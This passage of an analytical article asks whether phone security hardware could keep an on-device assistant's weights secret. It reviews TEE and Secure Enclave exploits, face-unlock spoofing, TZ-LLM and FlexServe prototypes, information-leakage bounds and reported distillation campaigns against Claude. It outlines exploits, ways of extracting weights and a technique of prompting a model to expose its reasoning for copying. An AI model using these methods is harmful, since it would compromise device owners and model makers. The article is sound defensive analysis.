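In the cases above, the TEE itself worked as designed. On the OnePlus 7 Pro, however, the fingerprint application inside the TEE leaked fingerprint images. Black Duck, a software security company, found that the application still had a factory-test command that took a picture from the sensor and returned it to Android. OnePlus had already disabled one part of the application that exported images, but the factory test, which did much the same thing, remained available. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the fault as CVE-2020-7958.

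An attacker needed root access, and according to Chen and He, the owner also had to touch the sensor. OnePlus fixed the fault by removing the command from the application.

Android still couldn't read the TEE's memory, but it could get a picture by requesting one. A similar leftover command that returned part of the matcher's memory could expose weights, however good the isolation. Such mistakes are easy to miss because several companies write the software. Black Duck suspected that much of the fingerprint library on the Android side came from the sensor's manufacturer, with only small changes by OnePlus.

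Black Duck notes that attackers have also exploited memory faults to run their own code inside TEEs. Code running inside the fingerprint application could presumably read the matcher too.

### Flaws that no update can fix

In July 2020, Xu Hao of the Chinese hacking group Team Pangu presented a flaw in Apple's Secure Enclave at a security conference in Shanghai, according to AppleInsider's *Security Enclave vulnerability seems scary, but won't affect most iPhone users*. 9to5Mac reported that the flaw affected every chip from the A7 to the A11. Notebookcheck's *Alarming “Unpatchable” exploit in Apple’s Secure Enclave* reports that an attacker must have the device in hand and that Apple can't correct the hardware with a software update. CnTechPost's *Chinese team finds 'unpatchable' vulnerability in Apple's Secure Enclave Processor* (2020) adds that Apple had fixed the flaw in the A12 and A13.

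At the time, the press didn't know exactly what an attacker could do with it. 9to5Mac compared it to checkm8, a 2019 exploit that lets an attacker run code when the main processor starts. CERT/CC, which publishes security warnings, lists the A5 to A11 chips as vulnerable to checkm8.

Of these cases, the 2020 flaw probably came closest to exposing a face network's weights. The A11's face-matching accelerator is inside the Secure Enclave, so someone with full control of the enclave could presumably have read the network as it ran. News reports discussed passwords, payment cards and biometric records rather than the weights.

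In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for a newer flaw in the next two chips, the A12 and A13, which are used in the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11. The flaw also affects two Apple Watch chips. The exploit gives an attacker control of the main processor from the moment the processor starts. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) describes checkm8 as the last publicly known exploit of this kind before this one.

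*Introducing usbliter8* (Paradigm Shift, 2026) traces the exploit to a fault in the USB controller that makes it write to the wrong part of memory. A memory-management unit should have confined the controller to its own area, but on these chips the startup code had set that unit to let everything through. On the A14 and later, the startup code appears to set the unit correctly for USB, and the exploit fails. Apple relies on the same type of unit to confine the Secure Neural Engine on its older chips, and that protection also depends on firmware setting the unit correctly.

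Paradigm Shift said the exploit doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave but could enable wider attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*. The stored face or fingerprint template and the matching process should therefore still be safe. The attacker needs the phone and a special USB device. Since Apple can't change the faulty startup code on phones it has sold, Paradigm Shift advises owners to switch to newer hardware.

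### Glue fingers and paper faces

Some attacks present a fake to the sensor and leave the hardware alone. Chen and He cite an earlier test in which the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, opened an iPhone 5S with a latex copy made from a photograph of a fingerprint. Cisco researchers said that fake fingers made with 3D printing and fabric glue got past 8 of 13 devices within 20 tries. Both attacks required a print from the owner and skilled work.

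On Samsung phones, a screen protector over the sensor could let an attacker's finger match with no effort. The protector's texture interfered with the matching software, and Chen and He say that the fault was exploitable only if the phone had added that texture to its template during an update. Samsung has since patched the fault. It shows a risk of adaptive templates, which may come to include something that isn't part of the owner.

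Face unlock has done much worse against printed photographs. Two consumer groups publish running totals:

| Source | Phones tested | Phones fooled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which?, since August 2022, as published in 2023 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, since October 2022, latest total | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Consumers' Association, since June 2023, phones still on sale in July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

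The first row comes from *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo*, a press release from the British consumer organisation Which?, and the second from the organisation's later account. The third comes from TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). The number 133 appears in both later rows by coincidence. The groups may have tested many of the same models, so their totals may not be independent evidence.

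The results worsened before they improved. Which? fooled 53 percent of the phones it tested in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024, then reported a 13 percent improvement in 2025. If that improvement is relative to the 2024 figure, about 63 percent of phones failed in 2025. Which? calculated the earlier rise this way, reporting it as 35 percent.

A phone's price is a poor guide to how well it resists fakes. Most of the phones that failed in the 2023 results were cheap or mid-range, but the Consumers' Association also fooled a Samsung S25 Ultra that cost 1,250 euros. Samsung seems to have improved since then. Biometric Update reports that Which? considers the Galaxy S26's resistance to fakes adequate.

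Phones with depth sensing did well. The photographs didn't fool Apple's Face ID in the 2023 tests, Biometric Update reported, and the Consumers' Association found face unlock safe on every Apple and Google phone it tested. Recent Pixels reject flat photographs using an ordinary front camera, so Apple's infrared hardware isn't necessary for that. Which? also makes an exception for a few "Pro" Android models. But a printed photograph is among the easiest fakes to make, and a phone that rejects one may still accept a good mask.

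These numbers don't measure how well the matcher is isolated, because a matcher in perfectly secure hardware would still open the phone if it accepted a photograph of the owner. According to the 2023 Biometric Update report, Google requires Class 3 for contactless payments above £45, so face unlock on the phones that failed shouldn't approve those. A thief with a photograph could still open the phone and any apps that were signed in. Which? says some makers now give clearer warnings when an owner sets up face unlock, but many Android phones still don't.

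### The missing thefts of weights

Apart from the fakes, most of these failures happened in something the matcher depends on, such as a file, a wire, a counter or a test command. That may be partly because researchers can examine those parts more easily. Anyone with a screwdriver can reach a sensor's wires, while Apple encrypts the Secure Enclave's firmware. The isolated software could have serious faults that outsiders haven't had a chance to find.

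None of these attacks took a matcher's weights from an isolated accelerator. Wu apparently obtained Face ID's weights, but from a stored file. The claim that nobody has stolen weights from a *correctly* isolated accelerator would be circular, because any successful theft would prove that the isolation was faulty.

The lack of known thefts of face networks is weak evidence that the isolation works, because few people had a reason to attempt one. A stolen template or an unlocked phone gives access to a person's data, and companies sell tools for getting it. Within a month of Paradigm Shift's publication, for example, the forensic software maker Elcomsoft had extended the exploit so that its tools could eventually decrypt and extract data from more iPhones (*A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches*, 2026). A face network is worth much less, and a competitor who stole one would be unlikely to announce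 it.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose we start out undecided, giving equal odds to sound isolation and to isolation that a capable attacker could break. Let *d* be the chance that, if it could be broken, somebody would have published a theft by now. If nobody has, the probability that the isolation is sound becomes

1 / (2 − d)

Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that anyone capable tried, a 50 percent chance that they succeeded, and a 50 percent chance that they then published. Then *d* is 0.025, and the probability rises only from 50 to 50.6 percent. If the weights had been a popular target and *d* were 0.8, it would rise to 83 percent. These inputs are invented, but the lack of a published break is weak evidence whenever *d* is small.

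People have tried hard to get users' data out of the Secure Enclave, and their attempts give some indirect evidence about how well the weights are protected. Someone who gained full control of the Enclave could probably read the weights as well, so if its newer versions have withstood those attempts, the weights are more likely to be safe too. But an attacker who wants user data has no reason to examine how a phone stores its network file, or whether a shared accelerator leaves traces of the weights behind when it switches back to apps, so those routes may have had very little testing.

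## Could an assistant model fit in the same hardware?

The isolation used for a face network, even if sound, can protect an assistant model only if the model fits inside it and runs at a useful speed. An assistant needs far more memory than face matching does, reads that memory far more often, and occupies an accelerator for much longer. Researchers have already dealt with several of these problems on small, phone-like computers.

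### A face match and an answer

Vendors don't publish their face networks, so a published one has to stand in for them. *MobileFaceNets* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a network designed for tasks such as unlocking a phone. It has 0.99 million weights, which take up 4 MB at four bytes each. The network performs 221 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, to turn one picture into an embedding. This took 24 milliseconds on a phone's ordinary processor, or 18 with a smaller picture.

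The network also needs memory for intermediate results while it runs. The largest set has 56 × 56 × 128 numbers, or 1.6 MB at four bytes each, and later layers can overwrite it.

The matcher in a real phone may well be larger than MobileFaceNet. Chen and colleagues list a 250 MB network that judged 99.83 percent of face pairs correctly on a standard test, compared with 99.55 percent for MobileFaceNet. A phone also needs a network to detect fakes, and Face ID works with depth maps as well as pictures. But even ten networks of MobileFaceNet's size would take only 40 MB.

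In June 2026, Apple announced two language models that run on its devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple squeezed the weights of its 2025 on-device model into 2 bits each. It says it also compressed the 2026 models substantially, but gives no number of bits. At 2 bits, the smaller model's weights take up

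3,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 750,000,000 bytes

or 0.75 GB. At 4 bits they would take 1.5 GB.

An assistant writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses practically all its active weights for each token, and they don't fit in the accelerator's small memory, so the accelerator has to read them from the phone's main memory again every time. At 20 tokens a second, it has to read 0.75 GB × 20 = 15 GB every second.

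| | Compact face network | Assistant with 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 4 MB | 0.75 GB at 2 bits each |
| Other working memory | About 2 MB | Grows with the conversation |
| Multiplications | 221 million per picture | About 3 billion per token |
| Weights read from memory | 4 MB per picture | 0.75 GB per token |
| Running time | 24 milliseconds | 15 seconds for 300 tokens |

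For one token, the assistant does about 14 times as many multiplications as the face network does for one picture, but it reads about 190 times as much data. The face network applies each weight more than 200 times on average, at different places in the picture. An assistant writing an answer uses each weight once per token and has to fetch it again for the next, so its speed depends mostly on how fast it can read memory.

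This could be a problem for the Secure Enclave, whose Memory Protection Engine decrypts and checks everything the Enclave reads. The face network's weights fill 62,500 blocks of 64 bytes. An assistant that reads 15 GB a second would need the engine to check about 234 million blocks a second, and perhaps entries in the integrity tree as well. Apple doesn't publish the engine's speed, so outsiders can't tell whether it would keep up. A designer could reduce the engine's work by leaving the weights out of the tree, because the tree is there to stop attackers from restoring old data, and weights don't change while a model runs. Encryption and tags might be enough to protect the weights if their key is used for nothing else.

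### The memory a conversation needs

To choose the next token, an assistant refers back to all the earlier ones. It would be slow to process the whole conversation again each time, so each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers for every token it has already handled. Engineers call this store the KV cache, for "key" and "value", the names of the two lists. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × length of each list × bytes per number × tokens

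Meta's open model Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and 32 layers. For each token in a conversation, every layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 32 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs about 0.5 GB on top of the weights. The model also reads all of this stored data for every new token, so at 20 tokens a second it reads another 10 GB a second from memory by the end of that conversation.

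The KV cache has to stay inside the boundary too. It contains a processed form of everything the user has typed, and an attacker trying to reconstruct the weights might learn something from it.

Apple's larger model shows how scarce memory is on a phone. At 2 bits per weight, its 20 billion weights would take up 5 GB. Apple keeps them in flash storage and copies only the ones it needs into main memory, where they would take up 0.25 to 1 GB at 2 bits each. The model chooses a set of weights when it reads the request and changes it only occasionally while writing the answer. Many models that use only some of their weights at a time choose a different set for every token, but Apple says flash is too slow for that. At 20 tokens a second, fetching even the smallest set for each token would mean reading 5 GB a second from flash.

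Another difficulty in protecting this model is that its file reads might reveal something about a request. In the prototypes described below, the ordinary operating system reads the encrypted model file for the secure side. If the assistant loaded different weights for different requests, the operating system could detect which parts of the file were loaded for each one.

### The cost of setting memory aside

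TrustZone can protect only a few regions of memory, typically eight, and each must be one unbroken physical stretch. Long stretches are hard to find once apps have scattered their data around, so phone makers usually reserve the TEE's memory when the phone starts. The reserved amount is small because TEE programs usually do jobs such as managing keys and checking the kernel. It would have to grow a great deal to hold an assistant.

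Suppose a phone with 8 GB of memory permanently reserved 1 GB for an assistant and its conversations. Every other app would share the remaining 7 GB. If the owner used the assistant for ten minutes a day, the reserved memory would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

The loss is larger than it seems, because phones put spare memory to use. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Wu who studied the iPhone XR) reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB immediately after it started. Android keeps recently used apps in memory so that they reopen quickly, and discards them when it needs the space. It can also reclaim memory from an ordinary app's model, since the phone can read the weights from storage again, but it can't reclaim memory that belongs to the TEE.

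Wu and colleagues measured the effect on performance using a small computer with 16 GB of memory. When the secure side permanently held 8 GB, a database program on the ordinary side slowed from 1,546 transactions a second to 883, a drop of 43 percent. When the secure side instead released its memory after every answer, the assistant took about two and a half times as long to start the next one.

That experiment reserved half the computer's memory. The weights of Apple's smaller model would need less than a tenth of that amount, so they should affect other apps far less.

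### Loading the model in stages

A phone could lend memory to the secure side only while the assistant is working, instead of reserving it permanently. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a system on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with 16 GB of memory, a Rockchip processor and a neural-network accelerator. They tested four open models with between 1.1 and 8 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each. The largest, Llama 3 8B, took up 7.9 GB.

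The first version tested was a simple one that loaded everything before it began. It took 2.3 seconds to prepare the software, up to 4.2 seconds to clear an unbroken block of memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. Reading the file from storage brought the total to 11.6 seconds. The TEE couldn't use the accelerator, so the ordinary processor then needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token request.

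Because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, the improved version can decrypt layer 2, read layer 3 from storage and clear memory for layer 4 while the network computes layer 1. The team also kept a copy of the prepared software, which removed most of the first 2.3 seconds.

In a rough calculation from the paper's figures, computing takes about 13 seconds, because the accelerator is about 12.5 times faster than the processor on this task. Clearing memory, reading the file and decrypting it take about 9 more. The first token would appear after about 22 seconds if these steps ran one after another, and after little more than 13 if they overlapped perfectly. In practice the overlap isn't perfect, because decrypting, clearing memory and part of the computing all use the same processor.

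Staged loading helps less with short requests, because the computation finishes sooner and the assistant has to wait for storage, which delivers about 2 GB a second on this computer. To shorten that wait, the system can keep the first layers in secure memory between requests, if the phone has room, and load the rest while those layers run. The operating system can request that memory back when other apps need it.

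A model like Apple's would load much faster. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, clearing 0.75 GB of memory takes about 0.4 seconds, reading the model from storage takes another 0.4, and decrypting it takes less than 0.1. The total is less than a second even if the steps run one after another.

### Lending memory without breaking it up

Lending memory has to be safe even if the ordinary operating system is hostile. In TZ-LLM, ordinary programs use the memory set aside for lending while the assistant is idle. When the assistant starts, Linux moves their data elsewhere and offers the freed memory to the TEE. The TEE checks that each new piece directly adjoins the memory it already has. Linux copies the encrypted weights into the new piece, and the TEE blocks Linux from accessing it before decrypting them. To return memory, the TEE wipes it and releases it from the end of the protected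 region, so the region stays contiguous.

FlexServe doesn't need an unbroken stretch of memory. A small hypervisor controls the ordinary operating system's access to memory page by page, and each page is only a few kilobytes. The operating system still sets how much memory the assistant gets, but it can't read the assistant's pages. Securing 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken stretch.

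If apps need memory back, the operating system can request it, and the secure side decides what to release. It starts with the weights of the least used models, because it can wipe them immediately and read them from storage again later. It releases stored conversations last, because it has to encrypt and save them before wiping them. The system returned 128 MB this way in about 3 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues had considered the same page-by-page approach and rejected it because the hypervisor's tables may add steps whenever an ordinary app looks up a memory address. In their tests, this slowed apps by 2 percent on average and 9.8 percent at worst for as long as the protection was on. Clearing an unbroken stretch of memory slows apps only while the model starts.

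Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown, 2.5 percent, and dealt with it by turning off the hypervisor's protection when nobody is using the assistant. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the operating system can then read the pages holding the weights, so the phone has to wipe the weights first. A phone that keeps weights ready for the next question has to leave the protection on, which slows apps.

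### Sharing the accelerator for a whole answer

An assistant also needs the neural accelerator that apps use. iPhones have shared theirs with the Secure Enclave since the A14, and Google's code suggests that Pixels do something similar for face unlock, so Wu and colleagues are too sweeping when they write that existing mobile devices always leave the accelerator on the ordinary side. But these phones share it for a brief, occasional task.

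The usual way to hand over an accelerator is to detach it from one side's driver, the program that controls it, and attach it to the other's. On the Rockchip processor this takes 32 milliseconds. A face match would need one handover at the start and one at the end, for a total of 64 milliseconds, which the owner would hardly notice.

If the assistant kept the accelerator throughout a 15-second answer, apps couldn't use it for tasks such as recognising objects in photos. Face unlock would have to wait too, unless the secure side could pause the assistant. If the assistant instead gave up the accelerator after every token, handovers would add 64 milliseconds to each 50 milliseconds of work, cutting its speed from 20 tokens a second to fewer than 9.

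Wang and colleagues made the handover much cheaper by dividing the driver. The Rockchip driver and the parts of Linux it depends on come to about 60,000 lines of code, which is a lot to trust. They left scheduling and power management in Linux and put about 1,000 lines in the TEE to start jobs and collect the results. When Linux gives the secure side a turn, the TEE does the following:

1. It blocks Linux from the accelerator's controls.
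2. It waits for any job that Linux has already started to finish.
3. It gives the accelerator access to secure memory and starts the assistant's job.

The TEE must wait for the earlier job to finish before it opens secure memory, or that job could copy the weights out. Linux can't repeat or rearrange the assistant's jobs, because the TEE numbers them and checks each one before starting it. A compromised Linux can therefore delay the assistant but can't change what it computes, much as Android can delay a fingerprint token but can't forge one.

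In FlexServe, the switch itself takes 0.21 milliseconds. At 20 tokens a second, two switches per token would add less than 1 percent to the time for each token. But neither paper describes clearing the accelerator's internal memory when it returns to the ordinary side. If a phone maker had to add a reset like Apple's, the assistant would probably have to keep the accelerator for several tokens at a time.

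### How much speed the prototypes lose

Both teams compared their systems with unprotected versions of the same models. An assistant's speed depends on how long the user waits for the first token, while the network processes the request, and on the steady rate at which the rest of the answer then appears.

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Orange Pi 5 Plus, 16 GB | NanoPC-T6, 16 GB |
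| Models | 1.1 to 8 billion weights, 8 bits each | 1.7 to 8 billion weights, 8 bits each |
| What isolates the memory | TrustZone regions that grow and shrink | A hypervisor's page tables |
| Wait for the first token | 5 to 28% longer than unprotected | 1.4 to 2.4 times faster than a TrustZone system with staged loading |
| Writing the answer | 1.3 to 4.9% slower than unprotected | 0.6 to 6.3% slower than unprotected |
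| Other programs | Up to 6.7% slower while the model starts | 2.8% slower on average |

The figures for the time to the first token use different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared their system with an unprotected model that also loaded its weights from storage in stages. For everyday chat, which has short requests, the wait was roughly 2.5 to 3.7 times as long as with an unprotected model already in memory. Most of the extra time goes into loading the weights, so an unprotected model that started from storage would also have much of this delay.

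Wu and colleagues report a speedup over a TrustZone system they built for comparison. That system uses staged loading and the accelerator, as TZ-LLM does, but it isn't TZ-LLM, and nobody has run the two teams' prototypes side by side. Both teams work at the same institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and share some members, so an independent test would be valuable.

Results might differ on a phone. Its storage may be slower than the NanoPC-T6's solid-state drive, which reads 2.65 GB a second. Its accelerator may also be faster, which would shorten the computation and leave less time for loading to happen in parallel. Staged loading would then look worse in percentage terms, even though the user would wait less.

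These results still show that memory and speed needn't rule out a protected assistant. Once the model is running, protection slows it by at most a few percent. The models the two teams tested are also harder to fit than Apple's, since Llama 3 8B at 8 bits takes about ten times as much memory as a 3-billion-weight model at 2 bits.

### What stays outside the boundary

The prototypes protect the weights against anyone who controls the ordinary operating system, but they give the user's words less protection. If an ordinary app asks the assistant a question, a compromised kernel can read the question and the answer as they pass through the app, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. FlexServe can sign a reply so that another device can verify which request produced it, but the signature doesn't keep the reply secret.

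Both teams exclude attacks on the hardware. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so somebody with laboratory equipment might read the weights from the memory chips while the assistant runs. A designer would want both the Secure Enclave's memory encryption and the prototypes' speed, but neither team tested that combination.

Some information about the model also leaks to the ordinary side. In TZ-LLM, this includes how much memory each part needs and how long each job takes on the accelerator. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reveal the network's structure, though not its weights. Structure was the part Wu couldn't recover on the iPhone XR. An assistant's structure is less of a secret if its maker has already described it, as Apple has done in outline.

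The teams also assume different attackers. Wang and colleagues want to stop a "curious user" from taking the model, so they count the phone's owner as a possible thief. Wu and colleagues assume that the phone starts with an uncompromised kernel, which an attacker then takes over. An owner who installed a different operating system before starting the phone would violate that assumption. The phone's startup checks would have to block that system or withhold the model's key.

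An assistant model could also run in a protected virtual machine. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes ASGARD, a 2025 system that works on existing Arm phone chips and runs a neural network in a virtual machine with direct access to the accelerator. Wu and colleagues say that the virtual machine needs its own operating system, which takes up memory, and that it slows the phone even when the assistant is idle.

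Other researchers have tried to save secure memory by putting only part of a model in the TEE and running the rest outside it, sometimes with scrambled weights. Wang and colleagues object that scrambling often doesn't work with heavily compressed weights, which phones need. They also cite attacks in which a thief uses a similar public model to reconstruct the scrambled parts.

### Apple's exclaves

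Apple has been building another kind of isolation, called exclaves, that might suit a large model better than the Secure Enclave does. An exclave is a component that runs on the device's main hardware, but the ordinary kernel can't read or change it and has to send requests through fixed channels. Recon's *Beyond XNU* (2026), a conference talk announcement, explains that exclaves run on a second, much smaller kernel that Apple calls the Secure Kernel.

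Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, reverse-engineered parts of this system and read the code Apple has published. A program called the Secure Page Table Monitor controls how every page of memory is used. Some pages belong only to the exclaves' side, and others are available to both sides for passing data. The device creates its list of exclave resources when it starts, and the ordinary kernel can't add to it afterwards. Most of the resources Steffin and Classen found deal with sensors and recording sound and video, but some concern the Neural Engine.

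Exclaves run on the main processor cores and the Neural Engine, at least on Macs, whereas the Secure Enclave has its own processor, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?*. An assistant could more plausibly run in an exclave, because it could use the phone's fast hardware instead of a slow security processor.

Apple seems to have introduced exclaves gradually. Random Augustine, quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *Apple Exclaves*, found that they aren't active on chips before the M4 and A18. According to a startup message that The Eclectic Light Company found on a Mac with an M4 Pro chip, no exclaves were assigned to the Neural Engine. Bryngelson's unofficial guide, in the chapter *Security and isolation*, reports that the M1's software already contained code for exclaves, but that its main functions did nothing. On the M5, according to the guide,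 those functions work, and programs for the Neural Engine run inside an exclave that can reach only specific regions of memory.

If Bryngelson is right, Apple already sells computers whose main neural accelerator works behind a boundary that the ordinary kernel can't cross. The boundary applies to programs in general, not just face matching. This arrangement is closer to what an assistant needs than anything in the Secure Enclave's documentation. But the account relies on one researcher's measurements, and Bryngelson doesn't report testing a language model.

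### Would an exclave hide the weights from the owner?

Researchers describe exclaves as a defence against a compromised kernel. Steffin and Classen conclude that taking over the kernel no longer immediately threatens the most trusted parts of the system. This benefits users directly, because malware that controls the kernel can't secretly use a component that Apple has moved into an exclave.

Hiding weights from the owner is a different goal, and it depends on how the weights reach the exclave as well as on what happens inside it. *Security and isolation* describes three checks that the Neural Engine's driver makes in the ordinary kernel before it accepts a program. The driver verifies a signature on the compiled program, confirms that the file in storage is one the system trusts, and stops one app from using another's program. These checks prevent tampering and keep apps apart, but they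 don't keep the program secret.

If the M5's kernel still makes these checks, it presumably handles the program, and perhaps the weights, before the exclave does. Unless they were still encrypted at that point, an owner who gained control of the kernel could copy them, even though the exclave would prevent the kernel from reading the model while it ran.

Apple could close this gap by encrypting the model file and releasing the key only to the exclave. Apple already has most of the parts it would need. The Secure Enclave protects keys, and the driver contains a function whose name suggests a handover from the Secure Enclave to an exclave. Bryngelson found this function working on the M5 but doesn't explain what it hands over. The function may be only for biometric matching.

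Outsiders would have trouble checking such a design. Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?* points out that iOS and macOS offer no way to inspect a running device at that level. Antid0te sells a research tool for such inspection, so it has a reason to emphasise the difficulty. Checking may become easier, since the speakers at Recon planned to teach researchers how to examine exclaves and find weaknesses in them.

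### Where phone assistants run today

Apple says its new models "run exclusively on-device and on Private Cloud Compute", its system of protected servers. Two run on devices and handle tasks such as dictation and spoken replies. The more capable models run on servers, with the most powerful on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres.

Apple presents this arrangement as a way to protect users' data. In its announcement, Apple doesn't say that the on-device models are in the Secure Enclave or an exclave, or which part of the chip runs them, and it doesn't promise to hide their weights. If Apple runs one of them on the Neural Engine of an M5, Bryngelson's account implies that it runs inside an exclave, but this would result from how that engine handles programs in general.

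Google has also divided the work between phones and servers. In 2023 it launched Gemini Nano, a small on-device model, on the Pixel 8 Pro through a system service called AICore. AICore is part of Android, so it runs outside the secure hardware. Google runs its larger Gemini models in its data centres.

Many app makers do less to protect their models. An earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues found that most mobile apps with on-device models didn't protect them at all. The others encrypted the model file, but an attacker could still copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model was running.

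## With memory to spare, would the design suit an assistant?

If a phone could hold a 3-billion-weight assistant in protected memory and run it at full speed, the ordinary operating system couldn't read the weights. But the assistant would still do a very different job from a face matcher. It writes long answers, accepts whatever people and apps send it, keeps track of a conversation and may operate other software. It also needs more trusted code than a matcher does, and its maker replaces it more often.

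Apple builds its security hardware around "limited and discretely defined functions", which leave an attacker fewer places to look for faults. Unlike face matching, an assistant's job of answering any question is not that kind of function.

### One bit or 17,000

A match decision is a yes or a no, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. It usually carries much less, because an expected result tells an observer very little. If a stranger matches with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

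H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At one in a million, this is about 0.00002 bits. After five failures, an iPhone demands the passcode.

An assistant picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, each choice carries up to log₂ 150,000 bits, or about 17.2. An answer of 1,000 tokens carries up to about 17,000 bits, and the user can then ask another question.

These figures are upper bounds on how much information leaves the boundary, not measurements of leaked weights. Written language is predictable, so a real answer carries far less than 17,000 bits. Some of the information it does carry comes from the question, and some from the random choices that assistants usually make between likely words.

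The bounds do give a minimum time for leaking the weights exactly. At 2 bits each, 3 billion weights are 6 billion bits, so an attacker would need about 350,000 answers of 1,000 tokens even if every bit revealed something new about the weights. One phone producing 20 tokens a second would take about 200 days to generate those answers. The compact face network described earlier has about 32 million bits of weights, which would take almost 900 years to leak at one bit per unlock and a hundred unlocks a day.

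However, a competitor rarely needs the exact weights. A model that behaves in much the same way may be good enough, and the competitor can train one directly on the assistant's answers.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes it, a "student" model learns to replicate a more powerful "teacher" by training on the teacher's outputs. The copier sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student is likely to write similar ones. For a question x and an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces

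L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, based on the question and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, it adds 1.6 to the total (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.2. The student has its own weights and may have a different structure. Nothing has left the boundary except answers that the maker meant to give.

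Developers often distil their own models. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes how the makers of an open 8-billion-weight model used it to train students with 0.5 to 4 billion weights, with between a half and a tenth of the computation that comparable small models had needed. The students learned from the teacher's scores for possible next tokens as well as from finished text. A protected assistant could keep those scores inside the boundary, but it would still have to release its answers.

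Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that a teacher is so useful because it can give feedback on every token, whereas training by trial and reward gives one number for a whole attempt. One report that Hugging Face cites found that distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours. A face lock's yes or no is more like the single reward, and the phone soon stops giving answers.

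### What the copying campaigns achieved

Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, published the most detailed figures on unauthorised distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

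| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
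| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check its records. Three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the agencies' accusations an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

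It is less clear how much the copiers gained. Anthropic reports significant improvements in its own distillation experiments, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but gives no scores. In an April memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House concedes that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. In *How distillation is used today*, the newsletter writer natolambert accepts that distillation is important in some stages of training but doubts that Chinese companies gain much by using the strongest American models to guide reinforcement learning.

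The costs of distillation are also uncertain. The US agencies say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on distilled data. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) found that distillation often uses more energy than ordinary fine-tuning once the teacher model's energy use is included, for only modest gains in quality. But the comparison is different for a company that can't build a strong model itself. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

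Copying one narrow skill can be very cheap. *D-Skill* (2026) compared how a stronger and a cheaper OpenAI model handled 99 spreadsheet tasks and turned the differences into written instructions for the cheaper one. This cost $3.28 and closed 83.4 percent of the performance gap on a spreadsheet benchmark. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), a small model replaced a large one for one type of decision. The large model cost about $1.90 to $7.70 per thousand decisions and gave the same answer to the same input only 72.7 percent of the time. The small model was more consistent.

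### Stealing weights and imitating behaviour

The copying campaigns that Anthropic describes went through customer accounts and never needed to read Claude's weights. Hardware that kept those weights perfectly secret would not have stopped the copying.

Stealing weights and imitating behaviour overlap somewhat, because a model's outputs can reveal some of its weights. If a model only multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, submitting a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else reveals one weight exactly. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a 2016 study that extracted simple models and shallow neural networks through their normal interfaces, and a 2024 study that used the same general approach to recover part of the weights of commercial language models. Isolation prevents software from reading the weights in memory, but the designer also has to consider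 what the outputs reveal about them.

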